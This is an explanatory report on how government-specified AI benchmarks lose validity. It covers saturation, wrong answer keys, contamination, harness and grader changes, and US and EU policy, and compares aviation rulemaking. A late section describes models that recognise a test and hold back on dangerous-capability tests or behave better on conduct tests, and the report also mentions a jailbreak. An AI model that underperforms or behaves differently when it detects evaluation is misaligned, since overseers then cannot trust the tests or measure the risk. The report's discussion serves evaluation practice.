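# Keeping government-specified AI benchmarks valid as models change

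## Where governments specify AI benchmarks and what the tests consist of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them, that measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Researchers and companies use benchmarks mainly to compare models, but governments have begun to use them to decide when a legal or official consequence applies. A US executive order of June 2026 directs the government to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models it asks to examine early. In the European Union, benchmark results are one of the grounds for placing a general-purpose model in the class with the heaviest duties.

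Government-specified benchmarks need upkeep. AI companies release new models every few months, and the tools used with the models and the ways of running them also change, but a rule stays the same until someone amends it.

In a hypothetical rule, a regulator chooses a benchmark of 100 computer-intrusion tasks and requires a government review of any model that solves 60 or more. The officials drafting it picture a single model working through each task alone, in one attempt, with a limit of 50 commands. Two years later, a developer submits a model that works as a team for hours, with one copy planning while a dozen others try different routes at once. It is unclear whether the 50-command limit applies to each copy or to the team. The model solves 48 tasks if the whole team is limited to 50 commands, but 71 with the setup that the developer's customers will use. The regulator could defend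 either figure, since 48 is comparable with the scores of earlier models and 71 is closer to what the public will encounter once the model is on sale. Only the score of 71 triggers a review, and the officials didn't specify which score counts.

### The parts of a benchmark

The same model can score differently in two runs of a benchmark, because a benchmark has several parts and a change in almost any of them can affect the score.

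The **items** are the individual questions or tasks. Suppose ten of the 100 intrusion tasks are faulty, for example because the target machine never starts or the answer key has the wrong password. A model that solves 57 of the 90 sound items scores 57%, which is below the threshold for review. If the benchmark's maintainer deletes the faulty items, the same 57 solutions give a score of 63%, which is above the threshold. Items can also stop being a valid test of a model if they appeared in its training data, which researchers call contamination.

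The **harness** is the software, tools, prompts and limits within which a model takes the benchmark. The argument over 50 commands is about the harness. More mundane details also matter, such as whether the model has a working web browser and how long the program waits before ending a task. A model that needs 40 minutes for a hard intrusion will fail it in a harness that stops after 30.

**Elicitation** is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing power or further training. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks because its developer trained it to refuse hacking requests. A tester who counts refusals as failures can record a score of at most 60. A tester who first removes the refusals with further training may record a much higher score, though the developer could fairly object that this is no longer the same model. The right approach depends on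 the risk the rule is meant to address, because ordinary customers of the company's service will encounter the refusals, while a thief with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can train them away.

The **grader** is the person, program or AI model that marks the answers, and graders err in both directions. Let *t* be the share of tasks that the model really solves, *s* the chance that the grader accepts a correct solution, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The expected score is then

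score = *t* · *s* + (1 − *t*) · *f*

With *t* = 0.55, *s* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.02, the score is 54.8%. If a more lenient grader accepts 15% of wrong solutions instead of 2%, the score rises to 60.7%. When the grader is an AI model, this can happen without anyone deciding to change the grading, because the supplier updates the model.

The **scoring rule** turns the marked answers into one number. Say that models get three independent attempts at each task. Model A has a 30% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Model B always solves the same 30 tasks and never solves any of the others. Their expected scores out of 100 are:

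| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the three attempts | 30 | 30 |
| Credit if any attempt succeeds | 66 | 30 |
| Credit only if all three succeed | 3 | 30 |

Model A's figures come from 1 − 0.7³ (at least one success in three attempts) and 0.3³ (success in all three). Counting any success makes sense in a rule about attackers, who can usually try again, while requiring success every time makes sense in a rule about software that a hospital depends on. The two models have the same plain average, so it doesn't show the difference between them.

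The **threshold** is the score at which the consequence begins. Moving it doesn't change a model's score, only whether that score triggers the consequence. A short test can't measure precisely enough for a sharp threshold. If the 100 items are a random sample of the tasks the regulator cares about, a model that can solve 60% of all such tasks will usually score between 50 and 70, depending on which items are in the sample. Narrowing that range to three points either side of 60 would take roughly 1,000 items.

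A rule that gives only a benchmark's name and a passing mark specifies the threshold and perhaps the test items. Everything else is part of the test method, the full written procedure for the measurement, which covers material, equipment, conditions, scoring and reporting. If the rule does not specify a method, whoever runs the test will choose one.

### From a score to a legal duty

To write a rule that bases a duty on a test score, a government has to infer from the score that the model has some capability, that the capability creates a risk, and that the risk justifies the duty. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion the government draws from the score, so it concerns all three inferences. It also depends on how the test is used. An intrusion benchmark might rank models well and still be a poor guide to which of them a government should examine before release.

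A high score is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. A model that breaks into 71 practice machines can evidently break into machines of that sort, unless it had seen the answers or fooled the grader. A model that breaks into 48 and fails on the other 52 might do better under different conditions or with more effort from the testers. A rule that exempts every model below a threshold relies on the weaker evidence, and officials are least likely to look again at the models it exempts.

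How much risk a model's capability poses depends heavily on facts outside the model. Real networks often have defenders, which practice machines may lack. Risk also depends on who can use the model, including whether defenders can, since the same skill helps intruders find flaws to exploit and engineers find flaws to repair. A benchmark score does not include this information, so the same score could support a finding of serious risk one year and modest risk two years later, once the targets have been patched.

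The last step, deciding what duty a risk justifies, is mostly a matter of political and legal judgment. Evidence can show whether a review before release tends to catch problems, but not whether catching them is worth 30 days.

Some rules are instead based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on a harness or grader. But regulators then have to infer capability from compute, and the relationship between the two changes as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Running a team of copies for hours, as in the invented case, also improves performance without adding to training compute.

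### What governments specify at present

Some official benchmarks trigger a duty. Others show that a developer has complied with one, as with the question bank that China requires providers of generative AI services to keep. Others only inform officials, buyers or the public. A benchmark's use affects what score a developer wants. If a high score brings a government review, the developer benefits from a restrictive harness and weak elicitation. If a high score earns approval, the developer has a strong incentive to prepare the model thoroughly, perhaps even tuning it to the test items. Maintainers therefore have to watch for artificially low scores in the first case and inflated scores in the second.

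Article 51(1) of the European Union's AI Act sets binding criteria for classifying a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk", the class with the heaviest duties. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to establish with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". It also qualifies if the European Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

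Article 51 mentions benchmarks, but the number it gives is for compute. It names no benchmark and sets no score, harness or grader. A provider whose model is below 10^25 operations but does very well on some hacking test can't tell from Article 51 alone whether the model belongs in the class. One advantage of this vagueness is that the article can't tie providers to an obsolete test. As the text stood in April 2026, the Commission could also amend the compute figure and supplement the benchmarks.

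The United States has gone further towards building an actual test, but less far towards making it binding. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with other officials.

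The label has modest formal consequences. Under Section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", whom they help to select. That release may come well before the public one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats the designation as the step that matters, because it determines which models the government asks participating developers to give it access to. Officials are meant to treat the same test result as a sign of both danger and usefulness, since Section 2 tells them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for their cyber defense, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

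The order's only reference to upkeep is the word "maintain". It does not specify how often to review the benchmark or when to retest a model. The lack of a retesting rule could matter quite soon, because a developer may submit a model that is still under development and continue training it after the assessment.

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework for developers had met its deadline, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A few days later, Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the companies at a White House meeting on the framework had agreed to the arrangement. The order makes the benchmarking process classified, and the framework was also still unpublished in mid-October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

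Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the framework as voluntary and notes that gaps could result if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

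The critics can point to an episode from the same month as the order, when the administration used export control law to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and noted that it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. A report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. The episode is decent evidence that a developer may feel unable to refuse the government, but it does little to show that the benchmark binds anyone, since the one forceful intervention on record did not use a benchmark. Legally, the classified test still triggers only a request.

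The White House has since added a second voluntary arrangement. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a committee of each board evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It commits the companies to these processes but leaves the choice of tests to them and their auditors.

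A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would impose legal duties that also depend on training compute. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), counting the original training run and any later substantial modification. That threshold is ten times the European one, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European presumption but not the American bill.

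Money then sorts the developers into tiers, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out:

- Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- A developer with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly independent audit.
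- Above $5 billion in revenues and at $10 billion or more in spending, it would have to retain a licensed verification organization for continuous assessment as well.

A new under secretary of commerce could raise these thresholds by rule. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day each.

The bill would largely let developers choose their capability tests, subject to minimum requirements that the under secretary would write. Its summary uses the word "benchmark" for the standard that the verification organization would apply, which is whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard does not include a set of test items. An assessor would probably still use test scores, and would have to settle every question about harness and elicitation without a prescribed method.

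None of this is law. Six House members from both parties introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no step beyond referral to committee as of early September. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

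On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and took comments until March 31. Of the documents covered here, it is the closest to an official test method but also the least binding, since its practices are voluntary. Its main readers are the technical staff who run evaluations. The practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results, including much of what is left unspecified when only a score and threshold are given. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". The agency also asked commenters when automated benchmarks are more or less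 useful than other kinds of evaluation.

Guidance of this sort is not binding by itself, but a purchasing office can require a supplier to follow a practice from the draft by copying it into a contract. NIST expects good evaluation practice to inform decisions about buying AI systems.

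## How to tell that a benchmark no longer measures what the rule assumes

When a regulator copies a benchmark into a rule, the meaning of its scores can change even if the text doesn't. Models may have become too capable for the test to distinguish them, their training data may contain the answers, or the computers that run the test may have more memory than before. These changes are rarely visible from the score alone, because a rise from 50 to 70 looks the same whether the models improved or the test got easier.

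### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when most tested models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Take a test of 200 items on which one model scores 97% and another 99%. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 200 + 0.99 × 0.01 / 200) = 0.014

The 2-point gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about two before they treat a difference as more than luck.

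The same gap in ability would be obvious on harder items. Under the logistic model, a standard tool for analyzing school exams, a test-taker of ability *a* solves an item of difficulty *d* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

A score of 97% puts a model's ability 3.48 units above the difficulty of the items, and 99% puts it 4.60 units above, so the two models are 1.12 units apart. If both then take 200 items whose difficulty lies halfway between their abilities, the gap looks like this:

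| | Easy items | Items of middling difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 97% | 36% |
| Stronger model | 99% | 64% |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.4 points | 4.8 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 1.4 | 5.7 |

An easy test would need about 3,100 items to show the gap as clearly.

The calculation assumes that all items in a set are equally hard, that a single ability governs performance on both sets, and that each answer is independent of the others. It also assumes that each model gets its own random draw of items. That last assumption is unrealistic because both models normally take the same 200 items, which makes the comparison more sensitive. Even with shared items, the easy test can't reliably distinguish the models. Scores of 97% and 99% differ by four items, and even if the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does plus those four, a split that lopsided happens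 by chance one time in eight.

How much saturation matters depends on the rule. If the threshold is 60%, every new model will exceed it. That is fine for a rule meant to catch all models with a certain ability, but useless for picking the few that officials should examine first. If the threshold is 98%, a model that can solve 97% of such items will reach it about 28% of the time because of which items happen to be in the test.

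*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many of 60 text benchmarks have saturated. For each benchmark, it divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error. It converts the result, *R*, into an index, e^(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the top five models are statistically indistinguishable. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more. Larger tests tended to have a lower index. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% scored 0.7 or more, compared with 55% of those older than five years, though the trend with age was not statistically significant.

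The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the index accounts for test size. It uses the square root of the number of items, rather than the number itself, to keep very large tests from dominating. If the models with 97% and 99% were fifth and first on a 200-item test, the index would be 0.86 with this adjustment, which counts as high saturation, and 0.13 without it, which counts as low. The index sorts benchmarks into five bands, and when Akhtar and colleagues removed the adjustment, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their ranking barely changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count, and an official who wanted a saturation limit to trigger a review would have to specify the exact formula. The study also found that private test items did not delay saturation, but the evidence is weak because only four of its 60 benchmarks were private.

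### From the tested items to others like them

A score of 60% can describe performance on the items in the test or estimate performance on all items of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Suppose a model always solves the same 60 of 100 intrusion tasks. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, but as an estimate of generalized accuracy, that 60% has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points.

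NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A regulator worried about intruders needs to know generalized accuracy, since intruders won't limit themselves to the benchmark's 100 tasks.

The publication recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this is the logistic curve from the saturation example, with a separate ability for each AI model and a separate difficulty for each item. It is "mixed" because it treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a larger population while estimating each AI model's ability as a fixed number. Keller and colleagues fitted such models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method gave narrower ranges for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires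 more assumptions about the data.

The estimated item difficulties show that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were particularly difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with which questions the models missed. A maintainer can also use the estimates to look for items that weak models solve and strong models fail. Such items often have a wrong answer key.

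If all of the AI models and items are new, a mixed model can't be used to tell whether higher scores come from more capable models or easier items. Raising every ability and every difficulty by one unit would leave the expected scores unchanged. To separate the two explanations, the data have to include some old items or an old model.

### Hacking tests in 2026

Several public hacking benchmarks had lost most of their usefulness by 2026. Cybench consists of 40 challenges in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Four Anthropic models scored 89%, 96%, 100% and 100% on 35 of these challenges, according to *Section 3*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the most capable models. These are Anthropic's results for its own models, and it has some interest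 in making them look good.

The co-founder of Armadin, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, made a stronger claim. He told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025, and that the company's agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. Armadin has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the article gives no scores. Harder tests have also come out since. The survey *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists the best reported scores by August 2026 as 93% on the older CVE-Bench, but about 70% on the newer ExploitBench and 35% on ExploitGym with six hours per task.

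Saturation made Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 look about equal on several tests, which led some people to think that Anthropic had exaggerated. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer ones that were not yet saturated. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90% ranges, 3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months, overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

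Some of the confusion also arose because Anthropic's model existed in two versions under one name. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint (a saved state of a model during development) that really was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that partner companies received in April was much stronger. An official who looked up a score by product name could easily have attached it to the wrong version.

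Keeping the tasks private doesn't prevent this kind of aging. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the same problem in the institute's own suite. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, measured in hours of a human expert's work. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Both had a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

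AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and it openly accepts that the limit understates their abilities. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, but the results would be a poor basis for a rule that exempts models below a certain level of danger.

### Wrong answer keys

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100%. In ExploitGym, a model has to use a known software flaw to run its own code on the target. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that this is probably possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws. If so, a perfect model would score around 65%, and a score of 35% would be more than half of the maximum.

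The most thorough evidence on faulty answer keys comes from programming. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified requires a model to fix a real problem in public software, and automatic tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that one OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

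That is 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If an honest solver failed all of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed to six points in six months. The test was at least as likely to explain the slowdown as the models approaching their limits, but anyone looking only at the scores might have concluded that the models were the cause.

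OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro and retracted the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. If every broken task were impossible, models could score at most about 70%, but the best models scored 80.3%, so some of the faults must let models pass. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass.

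FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, has had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) says that a June update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The maintainers corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that measured mathematical ability increased significantly on the new version.

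Scores that level off below 100% are a sign of errors in the answer key, especially if models from different developers fail the same items. Experts can check those items. They should also check a random sample of the items that models pass, because checking only the failures will find only the errors that lower scores.

### Contamination

Contamination is hard to avoid when a benchmark uses public material. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) looked at six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source repositories in the largest public collection of training code.

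OpenAI first noticed signs that a model had seen the benchmark's tasks in training when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a setting that the task description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced that setting. OpenAI then had another model, which could see the answers, question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google over 15 turns. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI has a conflict of interest in testing its competitors' models, but it published the transcripts of several cases, and they are hard to explain unless the models had seen the tasks before.

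*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) estimated how common such recall is. Experts gave each model only a task's identifier and a few fragments of the problem description, with no access to the software. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and recalled the actual fix or the tests on more than 18%.

Some apparent recall is good guessing or general familiarity with famous software. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes work by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file paths up to 76% of the time for benchmark material and up to 53% of the time for other material. Without that comparison, all of the 76% would have looked like memory of the benchmark.

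Contamination can also be widespread yet have little effect on scores. Wu and colleagues estimate which items a model has seen by checking whether it can complete distinctive lines of code from a repository, and then whether the official fix was still in that repository when the model's training data ended. They validated the method on three models with known training data. After they removed the suspect items from two benchmarks, the success rates of the top ten entries on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% of their original value, for example from 50% to below 40%. But the drop was 40% for entries from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025. Some of the drop may not be due to memorization, since the removed items could have been easier than the rest.

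Discarding a test just because most of its items have leaked would therefore be a mistake. A maintainer needs to know how much the leak changes the score, and the most direct way to find out is to compare models' scores on the old items with their scores on new items of the same difficulty that no model could have seen. In July 2026, NIST began a testing program that uses data kept from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

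Comparing a model's solutions with the official ones takes less work but is less conclusive. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for its own coding tasks and found that successful solutions generally differed from the official ones. This rules out word-for-word copying, but the models could still have remembered the general approach.

### Changed harness or elicitation

The computer running a benchmark can change the score even when the items and the model stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that models do by typing commands. The company ran the benchmark with six settings for memory and processing power and kept everything else constant. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than with strict ones.

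Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra room mostly prevented crashes, and the score changed no more than chance could explain. Beyond that, the model could try approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, and its score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6. The resource limit therefore helps determine whether the benchmark rewards economical programming or making use of whatever is available. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.5 points. This is one developer's experiment on its own models, but the maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to set the resource limits for version 4.0.

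The limit on how long a model may work has a larger effect. AISI varied this limit for many models in *More compute, more capability*. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

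Newer models gain more from a higher token limit than older ones do. A test with a fixed limit therefore understates the newest models' abilities the most, and the error grows with each release. For models from the past year, AISI's estimate of the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that used the same test method every year could get a steadily less accurate picture of what models can do.

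The cost of a larger token budget is manageable, at least for single attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, puts the cost of an average run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10. It also describes a hypothetical model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold that had seemed far off.

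A warning sign is that many runs end because they hit a limit. Testers can check by doubling the limit and seeing whether the score still rises. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" on this principle, although its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau at any budget tested on simulated network attacks.

A small change in a benchmark score may be random variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, even with nothing changed. A maintainer therefore has to repeat a test several times before attributing a 3-point shift to the harness.

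### An updated grader

When a supplier updates an AI grader, scores can shift on the same date for every model, including unchanged ones, and this shift is the main visible sign of the update.

Checking whether a new grader changes the scores takes little work if the maintainer has kept the answers from earlier runs. The maintainer runs the new grader on those answers, and any difference in the marks comes from the grader because the answers are identical. If 9 of 200 marks change, experts can read those 9 answers and decide which grader was right. Terminal-Bench now uses its version number to indicate this situation. A change in the second digit means that users have to regrade stored answers but don't have to run the models again. The stored answers should include some from recent models, because older models' answers may not contain the shortcuts that the new grader wrongly accepts.

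### Models that recognize a test

Some models can infer from a task's wording or tidy setup that it is probably a test, and then behave differently, much as software in some diesel cars did during emissions checks. A model that holds back on a test of a dangerous ability will score too low, and one that behaves better than usual on a test of conduct will look safer than it is.

A benchmark may no longer measure what the rule assumes if remarks about being tested appear in the model's written reasoning, or if the model behaves worse in ordinary use than the test predicted. Testers can check by running the same task in two versions that differ only in how artificial they look. A difference in behavior shows that the test has a problem, but similar behavior is weaker evidence that the test is sound, because both versions may have looked like tests to the model.

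### A weaker link between score and risk

A test can measure an ability accurately and still become a poor guide to risk as defenses improve or attackers gain cheaper access to models. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. In hacking tests, for instance, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network.

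The visible sign is that real-world events stop tracking benchmark scores, though those events can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organizations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Mythos Preview became available to partners, and 262% more in May. The increase is consistent with the model's high scores, but much of it may reflect more searching, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to look for flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from the model.

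A rule that treats a high accuracy score as evidence that a product is fit for use may overlook whether the product is reliable. Researchers at Princeton tested 14 models and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability, which includes giving consistent results from one run to the next, improved only marginally. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns buyers not to assume that a more accurate model is more dependable. The findings are preliminary and rest on a small set of benchmarks, but they suggest that a product that passes an accuracy test may be less dependable at work than a buyer would expect.

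### Separating a real gain from an artifact

Suppose a maintainer has kept a two-year-old AI model unchanged as a reference. It scored 41 on the benchmark's 100 tasks when it was new. A new model now scores 70, above the government review threshold of 60. Before treating the 29-point difference as progress, the maintainer reruns the reference model with the current harness and grader, then gives both models 100 fresh tasks of the same kind.

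| | Original tasks, old setup | Original tasks, current setup | Fresh tasks, current setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 41 | 47 | 46 |
| New model | not run | 70 | 61 |

The reference model gained 6 points from the new setup alone. It scored 1 point lower on the fresh tasks than on the originals, so the two sets are probably about equally hard. The new model scored 9 points lower, and the extra 8-point drop suggests that it had been exposed to some of the original tasks. The remaining 15-point gap between the models on the fresh tasks is the best estimate of real progress.

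With 100 tasks in each set, these figures are rough. If the scores are independent, the 15-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so the new model is probably better. The 8 points attributed to exposure are less than one standard error and could easily be chance. The score of 61 on fresh tasks has a standard error of 4.9, so the model's true rate could be above or below 60. Subtracting scores is also unreliable near 0% and 100%, where a point represents a different amount of ability than it does elsewhere on the scale, so the maintainer should compare abilities on the logistic scale in those ranges.

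The table has no score for the new model under the old setup. Newer models tend to gain more from larger budgets, so the new setup may have added more to the new model's score than the 6 points it added to the reference model's. The maintainer should run the new model under the old setup and then change one condition at a time, for example the token limit first and the memory second. If the new model scores 58 under the old setup, the changes added 12 points. Some of those points may reflect fewer crashes. Others may reflect abilities that customers and attackers can also use, and a regulator would not want to subtract those.

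All of this depends on the reference model staying the same. A model available only through a company's online service may change or disappear, so the maintainer needs a stored copy of the weights and the software that runs them. The reference model's training data should also predate the original tasks. Otherwise, its scores on those tasks will be inflated, and the new model's exposure to them will look smaller than it is.

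## How aviation, medical devices and consumer products bring a revised test into force

A maintainer who finds a wrong answer key or an outdated token limit may be able to fix the benchmark within days. But if a regulation cites the old version, the fix may have no legal effect until a government acts. US regulators of airplanes, medical devices and household products have had this problem for decades, because private committees write many of the tests they rely on and revise them on their own schedules.

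Most of these tests are consensus standards, technical documents that a standards body's committees agree on. They are voluntary until a government adopts them. An agency can make one binding by citing it in a law or regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. The citation normally covers a single edition, so the old edition stays binding after the committee publishes a new one. Regulators have several ways to bring the new edition into force. Some are much faster than others, and under some, the new edition takes effect even if the regulator does nothing.

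### Small airplanes: objectives in the rule, methods outside it

Part 23 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) design rules for airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a takeoff weight of up to 19,000 pounds. Until 2017 it prescribed many design details and sorted airplanes largely by weight and type of engine. The FAA explained in *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) that this had worked because weight and propulsion used to be a good guide to performance and complexity. When manufacturers began to build light airplanes with high performance, the FAA added tougher requirements for them, some of which ended up applying to simple, slow airplanes too. Rules that sort AI models by training compute have the same weakness.

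A manufacturer whose new technology did not fit the old rules needed an exemption, a special condition or a formal finding that its design was equally safe. The FAA then had to repeat the paperwork for the next applicant.

The rewritten Part 23 sets safety objectives and leaves the methods to other documents. Under *Accepted means of compliance* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant has to use a "means of compliance" that the FAA accepts. A means of compliance is a detailed design standard that achieves the rule's safety intent. For example, the rule covers the protection of occupants in an emergency landing, while the standard gives the force an engine mount has to withstand.

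The change took almost ten years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The FAA and industry begin a study, which recommends general requirements backed by industry standards |
| August 2011 | The FAA charters a committee of manufacturers, trade associations and foreign authorities |
| September 2013 | The FAA starts the rulemaking; two months later, Congress makes it mandatory |
| March 2016 | The FAA publishes its proposal, which draws 692 comments |
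| December 30, 2016 | The FAA publishes the final rule |
| August 30, 2017 | The rule takes effect |
| May 11, 2018 | The FAA accepts the first set of industry standards written for it |

The FAA delayed the rule's effective date by eight months to train engineers, write guidance and give industry time to develop new means of compliance. Another eight months passed before it accepted the first standards. Manufacturers could get airplanes approved in the meantime because the FAA had decided to accept the old Part 23 as one means of complying with the new one, except for the sections that had become stricter, on controllability, stalls and icing.

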